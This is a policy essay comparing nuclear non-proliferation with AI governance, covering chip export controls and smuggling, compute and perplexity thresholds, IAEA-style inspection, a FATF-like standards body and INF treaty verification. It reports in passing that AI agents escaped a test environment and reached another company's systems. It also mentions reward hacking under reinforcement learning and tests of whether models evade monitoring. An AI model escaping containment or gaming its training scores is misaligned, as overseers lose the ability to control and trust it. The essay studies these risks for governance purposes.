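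Controls on chips work only until someone steals or publishes a model comparable to those the controls are meant to prevent. Fissile material controls keep working even after other countries have built bombs, because each new country still needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Export controls and smuggling

Governments already control chips to some extent. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales, and that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department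 said it would consider applications case by case and limit a company's shipments of a given chip to China to half the volume it sold to American customers.

Nuclear suppliers have faced the same temptation. In the 1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and dropped both deals only after heavy American pressure. But those were a few large contracts for equipment with an obvious military use. AI chips are among the most valuable products in the world, and American officials disagree about whether selling them to China is dangerous at all. Some argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, an argument that few, if any, non-proliferation officials would make about plutonium.

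Smugglers also get chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s in one place, they could carry out nearly five runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at once. By contrast, the largest known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in 1994, were about 3 kg each, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity. Seizures don't measure everything that smugglers moved, but the difference in scale is very large.

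US authorities have described some of the smuggling methods in court cases. On 8 December 2025, the day of Trump's announcement about the H200, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the group had sent many of the servers on to China and set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect.

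That trick would be much harder with nuclear material. An inspector who suspects that a canister holds something other than plutonium can measure its radiation without opening it. Sastry and colleagues note that many nuclear inspections depend on matching radioactive emissions to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, and that chips have no comparable signature. An auditor can expose a dummy server by switching it on and running a calculation on it, but this requires access to the machine and enough time to test a representative sample.

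How much the leaks matter depends on what the controls are for. If a single smuggled shipment could cause a catastrophe, as 25 kg of uranium-235 could, controls that let 140,000 chips through in a year have failed. If the purpose is to keep a rival's total computing power well below one's own, they may still help. American officials have mostly defended the controls as a way to stay ahead in computing power, while people who cite nuclear non-proliferation as the model usually have in mind stopping every shipment.

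### A threshold that moves

Lawmakers have also used computation to decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk." A California law that took effect in January 2026 also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

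*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains the appeal of thresholds based on training compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, regulators can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The EU also counts later training and the generation of artificial data. Two regulators could therefore calculate different totals for the same model.

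A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the start takes 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>t</sup> after t years. The requirement drops below 10<sup>25</sup> once 3<sup>t</sup> exceeds 10, after ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. By then, 800 chips running for a year can do what originally took 8,000, while the plutonium threshold stays at 8 kg.

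The rate of one third is an assumption, and published evidence supports rates on either side of it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. A more recent figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on standard hardware. The time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...* (July 2026). That averages about fivefold a year.

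| Source of the rate | Fall in computation per year | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> to become 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Doubling every nine months | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| NanoGPT speedrun | About 5 times | 1.4 years |

The speedrun rate is probably higher than the rate for frontier models. Some of the gains came from making better use of the hardware, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. The speedrun model is also tiny. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cautions that AI agents may find good solutions to "toy" training problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. The same may be true of human researchers.

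Comparing two well-known models gives a rate near the middle. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on most standard tests. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a sixth as many, which is a reduction of a little under threefold a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, and V3 also learned from the output of another DeepSeek model. But V3 was a better model than GPT-4, and its training used well under the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded.

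By 2026 the higher threshold had the same problem. Biden's officials had chosen 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it, to cover the next generation of models. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic, one of the leading companies, released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

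### Measuring the model instead

If the same computation yields more capability every year, it might be better to measure the model itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring a model by how well it predicts text it has not seen.

At each point in a passage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to that token. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

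Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to settle open mathematical problems. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He would like the leading companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They would then agree on the next limit.

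Loss is an attractive measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Two models with the same loss are equally good at prediction, even if one took a tenth of the computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

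The published data also suggest that any fixed limit could soon be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The worked example can't use this new rate, because loss falls when a company buys more chips as well as when it finds better algorithms. But a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

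The cause of the acceleration is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up and may not last. OpenAI partly supports this. It attributes most of the change to long-term investment in research and computing and only a small part to AI doing the research, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

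### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss ignores what happens after pretraining. Developers go on to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. This can make a model much more capable without changing the loss of the base model underneath. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine results from many tests of ability:

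| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies to use more reinforcement learning. That could itself be dangerous, because a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to earn points in ways its developers didn't intend.

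He also warns that companies could manipulate the measure. A company could stay within the limit by making its model look worse at prediction. For example, if the test consists of computer code, the company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model programming later. A limit on the mass of plutonium doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can make a given quantity of plutonium weigh less.

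Pachocki had conceded much of this. OpenAI lists several weaknesses of perplexity, including that it ignores later training and makes it hard to compare companies that use different data. A third weakness is that text is partly unpredictable, so loss can never reach zero and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, a small fall in loss would mean a large gain in ability. Companies can make comparisons when they cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, using the same method of dividing text into tokens, and reported 0.819, but OpenAI had to share a private test set.

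The two men disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Pachocki always meant to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan would rely more on tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and would place outside auditors inside the companies. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

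Kaplan's argument against a limit based on loss alone is more convincing than the case for one. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's loss barely changed while its models improved enormously, so a company could have respected such a limit and still produced most of the advances that worried people. His alternatives also have drawbacks. Tests of ability go out of date as models master them, and an outside auditor needs far more access and judgement than an inspector weighing fissile material. An agreement that uses several measures also gives the parties more to argue about.

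### What chips are still good for

Even if chips are harder to control than plutonium, they may still be the easiest AI input for governments to control. Sastry and colleagues compare them with the other inputs, which are data, algorithms and trained models. Those are all information, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects made by a concentrated industry, and large clusters of them use a lot of power.

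Changes in training have weakened compute thresholds more than they have weakened chip controls. When companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, regulators could roughly predict a model's capability from the resources that went into it, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Companies then turned to reinforcement learning, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes. This made a count of pretraining operations a worse predictor of capability, but reinforcement learning also runs on chips and needs many of them at scale.

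Serving a popular model to its users also takes a lot of computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that it can take several orders of magnitude more than training the model. Chip controls can therefore limit dangers that depend on scale, such as a country automating most of its weapons research, but they do little about dangers that require only one copy of a model, such as a terrorist using it to help make a pathogen.

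Sastry and colleagues accept that progress in hardware and software will erode many of these controls. They suggest that the controls may determine when people get a capability, and who gets it first, more than whether they get it. This is a more modest aim than that of nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep bombs away from most countries permanently. A delay only postpones the problem unless governments and companies use the time to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws that a new model could exploit.

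No one should expect a compute threshold to work like the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to pick out which models regulators should examine. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has some paperwork to do, but regulators will still miss a dangerous model below it unless they have another way of finding it. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. Yearly updates are difficult if the threshold is in a treaty that every party has to ratify again, so negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for changing it.

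Model weights need separate protection because chip controls stop working on a model once its weights are stolen or published. A company that keeps its weights private needs security good enough to resist foreign intelligence services, while one that plans to publish them needs to test for dangerous abilities before release, because it cannot recall the copies afterward.

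## The nuclear inspection agency and proposals for an AI equivalent

Limits on fissile material are only useful if someone checks that countries observe them. The IAEA has done this since 1957, and it is the nuclear institution people most often propose copying for AI. Some proposals assume powers it has never had. It cannot inspect a country without that country's agreement or punish one that cheats.

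### What the agency does

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, trace its two tasks, promotion and inspection, to its statute. The agency promotes nuclear technology for radiotherapy and food safety as well as for power stations. The two tasks can conflict, because an engineer who learns to run a research reactor also learns things useful to a weapons programme. But the promise of technical help gives poorer countries a reason to join, and the agency now has 180 members.

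The IAEA has a modest income. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, the same in cash terms as the year before. Total planned spending is €759 million, some of which still needs donors. Verification gets €171.4 million. The agency employs about 2,500 people, including a few hundred inspectors. Members do not always pay what they owe. In May 2026 the EU's diplomatic service complained in *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025, was still outstanding.

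### How inspections work

Safeguards begin with an agreement between the agency and a state. Most members of the NPT have a comprehensive agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors visit those places and check the nuclear material against the declaration. The five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are exempt, although they let inspectors into some civilian sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular items.

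Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors mostly check what a state has declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997 helps them look for undeclared activity. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and let inspectors into more places, usually within 24 hours. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory that can identify single particles of enriched uranium.

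In June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which had also brought the protocol into force. The protocol allows the agency to find out more. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the agency concluded only that their declared material was still in peaceful use, according to Energy Jobline (2025), and reached no conclusion about whether they had undeclared material.

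In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about eleven days a year for each location.

If inspectors find a breach, or a state blocks their work, the agency's director general reports to a board of 35 governments. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Wasil (2024) emphasises in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency's own powers end there. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

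### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all present. At the same time, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to open its facilities. The inspectors had done their job correctly, but that job was to check Iraq's declaration, which omitted the weapons programme.

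North Korea's declaration was false too, but inspectors noticed. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples from the plant showed that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. The board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

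Iran's case has lasted longer. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities. Inspectors investigated, the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. Wasil traces the path from those sanctions to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted far more intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

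On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, according to the IAEA (2025). By November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, but a new war began in February 2026 and damaged more facilities. Grossi said in June that inspectors would return to the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, as Pandey (2026) reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. In October he was still urging Iran, at the Security Council, to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

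The agency last estimated, in June 2025, that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would normally enrich it further before making a weapon. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency cannot verify the stockpile and does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Its inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power station. Head Topics' *تضاد دیدگاههای آژانس و ایران بر سر دسترسی به تأسیسات هستهای* reports that Grossi told the board in November 2026 that he could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

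In 2023, Afina and Lewis called the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and thought the agency had helped prevent proliferation everywhere except North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". The claim about Iran is harder to make now. Still, outsiders knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had before the attacks because inspectors had been measuring it, and they lost track of it when the inspectors' access ended.

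Iran replies that inspections cannot go back to normal while it faces the threat of further attacks, and that the sites inspectors want to visit are the ones the United States bombed. The argument is self-serving, but it raises a problem for any AI agency, because a government may worry that if it tells inspectors where its largest data centres are, it will also give a rival a list of targets.

### Which functions would work for AI

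Interest in an international AI agency faded and then returned. In early 2024, Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the search for a single institution had faded within a year of OpenAI's proposal, and predicted a collection of overlapping bodies instead. In September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an international institution that would set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory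 tests and a possible oversight body. More than 30 countries eventually backed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, which left open whether AI needs a new institution, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

An "IAEA for AI" could do several different things, and the obstacles differ for each.

Setting standards is among the easier IAEA functions to copy for AI. The IAEA publishes safety standards that national regulators can adopt. Such standards don't depend on a material that inspectors can count, but governments do have to agree that there is a danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that they did not yet agree about AI, because nobody had established a credible path by which it could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis went further, finding no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk. They thought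 that talk of one distracted people from the harm AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in developing countries.

There is more agreement now than in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports. Regroup Playbook cites an internal UN count in which almost two-thirds of leaders raised AI in their speeches to that autumn's General Assembly, but their proposals ranged from a set of global principles to a UN convention.

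Sharing information in an emergency should also be possible. The IAEA runs a centre that passes on news of nuclear accidents and arranges help for countries that ask for it. Wasil thinks a similar centre could help governments prepare for AI emergencies. It would mainly need companies and governments to report incidents promptly, which a law can require.

Sharing benefits is harder to judge. The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, and a country that wants help with reactors or radiotherapy has few other sources. With AI, anyone can download an open-weight model or pay a company for access to a better one. An agency could still offer poorer countries computing power and training, which many of them lack. But the threat of withdrawing help would matter little to a country that can get good models elsewhere.

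### Inspecting AI companies

The sharpest disagreement is over inspection. Afina and Lewis think safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because AI is mostly software and doesn't leave the kind of traces that can expose secret nuclear work during a routine visit. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI is technically almost impossible, given the secrecy of advanced projects and the number of users (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Grossi doubts an AI agency would work for similar reasons. Participants in the 2026 FAS workshop also wanted new frameworks for AI.

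In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the supply of computing power is easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear material, because it depends on ASML and TSMC, which have no equivalents. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best chips. Brundage imagines an agency that knows where the biggest data centres are, checks that no chips have gone missing and that nobody has carried out model weights on a thumb drive, and audits the most important systems. Its staff would need to be highly international, and nearly every government would have to trust them to report only facts.

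Brundage is probably right about the largest data centres, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. He accepts that an agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but have great difficulty with the top hundred, let alone the top thousand. He says it might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing down research. He compares this with Iran, where inspectors could measure enrichment on a large scale but could not tell whether the government had decided to build a bomb.

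An AI agency could do much of what the IAEA did before 1991, which was to visit declared sites and check declared equipment. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA also learned to look for undeclared work, which would be harder for an AI agency. Nuclear inspectors can look for such work because enrichment and reprocessing leave particles behind, but running a copied model in an undeclared building leaves no such trace.

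An AI agency would also have to inspect different countries than the IAEA does. The IAEA works mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it has never verified the arsenals of the leading powers. The most advanced AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that exempted the leaders would miss most of the activity it was meant to monitor. Because these companies are privately owned, inspectors would also need access to their trade secrets.

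Funding could also be a problem. American cloud companies planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The IAEA's verification budget is about $200 million. An AI inspectorate on that budget would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire people who understand frontier models.

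### Enforcement

The IAEA has little enforcement power of its own, and people overestimate this function more often than any other. Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), even though it can inspect a member at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia, which has a veto on the UN Security Council, supported Syria, and the Council took no stronger action.

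An AI agency that referred cases to the UN Security Council would face the same veto problem as the nuclear agency, but in a more serious form. The United States and China both have vetoes, and their companies are the most likely to be involved.

Brundage wrote his essay while bombs were falling on Iran, and he considers enforcement the main limit of an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet they did not prevent a war. He still thinks an AI agency might be necessary, because most governments want to stop AI from going rogue or helping people make biological weapons. Common minimum rules would reassure each government that its rivals were taking basic precautions. But the agency could not tell governments what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules.

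A referral to the Security Council also takes time. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if Iran broke the agreement. Brundage thinks the breakout time for AI could be hours or even seconds for some changes, though it could also be months. If it is very short, a correct report from inspectors might arrive too late to be useful.

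### Forty years to stronger powers

Nuclear inspection developed slowly. The agency was founded four years after Eisenhower's speech. Governments settled the terms of comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, after the NPT took effect, and approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, forty years after the agency began. Dozens of states with safeguards agreements still do not have the protocol in force. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it.

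AI is advancing much faster than the IAEA developed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could complete software tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours, with 50% reliability. Two years earlier, the best models could complete only two-minute tasks with the same reliability. Task length therefore grew almost 150-fold in half the time it took to set up the IAEA. If governments founded an AI agency in 2027 and strengthened it at the IAEA's pace, it would get its equivalent of the Additional Protocol in 2067.

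This comparison is a little unfair, because governments saw no urgent need for stronger inspections until they found out about Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. They then took six years to prepare the protocol, and the agency began using some new methods, such as environmental sampling, before it was ready. But six years is still a very long time for AI. At the end of 2020, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple arithmetic.

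Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, draws the opposite lesson from the early years. In July 2026 he complained that the UN deals with AI only after companies have released it, and has no technical staff who can examine a frontier laboratory's work. American and Chinese reluctance does not discourage him, because he recalls that a nuclear inspection agency looked just as impossible in 1953, when the ability to make bombs was concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union. He notes that both governments eventually decided it was better to see what the other was doing.

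In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the IAEA largely because it would inspect other countries, and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. It did not open their weapons programmes to each other. The precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing might support an AI agency that inspects other countries, but it offers little evidence about whether they would let inspectors into their own laboratories.

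Accascina's proposal is much more modest than his history. He wants the UN to set up a small permanent unit to evaluate models, using its existing computing centre. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he would invite the companies to extend those agreements to the UN. The companies would gain a safety credential valid beyond those two countries, and the other 191 UN members would get assurance that they cannot produce themselves. The unit would need neither fissile material nor a treaty. It could test only the models that companies chose to submit, so it could not help find secret ones.

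### Evaluating a whole country

Borrowing the IAEA's methods may be more useful than copying its structure. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the tools that the agency's safeguards department uses, and assesses whether AI could have an equivalent of each and how difficult it would be to introduce. She takes no position on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI.

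The IAEA uses these tools together in what it calls state evaluation. About once a year, analysts assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. They look for contradictions between what the state reports, what inspectors collect in the field, and information from other sources, including news, scientific papers, trade records and other governments. For example, a country that reports no interest in enrichment but has been buying centrifuge parts will have to explain the purchases.

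Krawec examines three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Whose cooperation it needs | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, updated twice a day | Public database of model releases, research papers, leaks and chip shipments | Nobody's | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | Companies publish incidents, audits and the results of safety tests | The companies' | Medium |
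| Itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | A central body with the power to demand it | Low |

The database is the most practical because independent researchers could start it without permission from any government or company. At the IAEA, software gathers the items and ranks them by likely relevance, and the analyst responsible for each country confirms or discards them.

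An AI inspection agency could check these streams against each other. Suppose a company reports 50,000 H100 chips at one site. Each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the site should use around 70 megawatts. If the local utility is supplying 150 megawatts, the site may have another 57,000 chips that the company has not reported, though neither the chip count nor the power supply would be suspicious alone.

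This method partly compensates for the lack of a radioactive signature by finding hidden activity through contradictions between records. However, the tools that Krawec considers most feasible depend on public information or what companies choose to reveal. The hardware list, which would give analysts a reliable record to compare with other evidence, needs a kind of authority that does not yet exist.

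### A standards body instead of an inspectorate

Because inspection is so difficult, several writers now look outside the nuclear field for a model. In May 2026, Shlomit Wagman argued in Fortune that finance is a better one, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. Regroup Playbook argues for aviation, whose rules have adapted as aircraft developed from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* points out that governments have quickly founded international bodies before, such as the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

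Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out the most developed plan in a December essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Zougla published in Greek. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China at present. He proposes a body that would set safety standards for AI, certify the countries that meet them and name those that do not. It would not send inspectors into companies. His models are the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and, above all, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering.

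G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, and it puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a risky client can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It can also act quickly, and adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

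Under Trager's plan, an AI standard might forbid the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside monitoring of companies, or allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Each government would write the standards into its own law, and the body could check by reading those laws. It would learn about compliance from companies that supply computing power and from information that developers agreed to share. Members could refuse to buy AI services from badly regulated countries or to sell them what they need for AI. For example, the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips. Trager believes governments could set this up within months, and that Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did.

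The plan avoids the IAEA's dependence on a measurable material and would be much faster to set up. But the FATF's influence depends on almost every bank needing access to dollars. Advanced chips and the machines that make them might serve the same purpose for AI, at least against a small country that tried to attract companies with weak rules. They would be less effective against the largest powers. In 2016 the FATF's assessors found that the United States did not comply with the FATF standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

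A country's laws also reveal little about whether anyone obeys them. The FATF found in 2022 that most countries had adopted the laws it recommends, but many were not enforcing them effectively. Trager's data from computing providers would help if the providers reported honestly and the computing took place on their machines. A government could still pass the legal test while running a secret project on its own chips, much as Iraq ran a secret nuclear program in the 1980s while it belonged to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement in force.

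## Verifying missile treaties and verifying limits on AI

Trager's standards body would not send inspectors into AI companies. During the Cold War, however, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect some of their most secret military bases. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each side measured the other's missiles and watched them being destroyed.

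### How the two sides checked the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Roland Lajoie, the head of the American inspection agency, described the work in *The INF Treaty* in 1988, a few months after it began.

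The two governments first exchanged lists of their banned missiles and related equipment, with numbers, dimensions and locations. The Soviet list covered 117 places in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. American teams of up to ten people had 60 days to check it, and averaged two inspections a day. They mostly used simple tools, such as scales. The Soviets first said that the SS-20, the missile that worried the Americans most, was too unstable to leave its climate-controlled canister, but they eventually took one out and separated its two stages for the inspectors to weigh and measure.

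Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. The Americans burned the fuel out of their Pershing rocket motors, crushed the casings, and sawed their cruise missiles in half. The Federation of American Scientists counts 129 American teams at Soviet eliminations in the first three years. The Soviets destroyed the last of their 654 declared SS-20s in May 1991. Inspectors also confirmed that former missile bases had closed. They could return to listed sites at short notice up to 20 times a year at first, and 10 times a year by the end.

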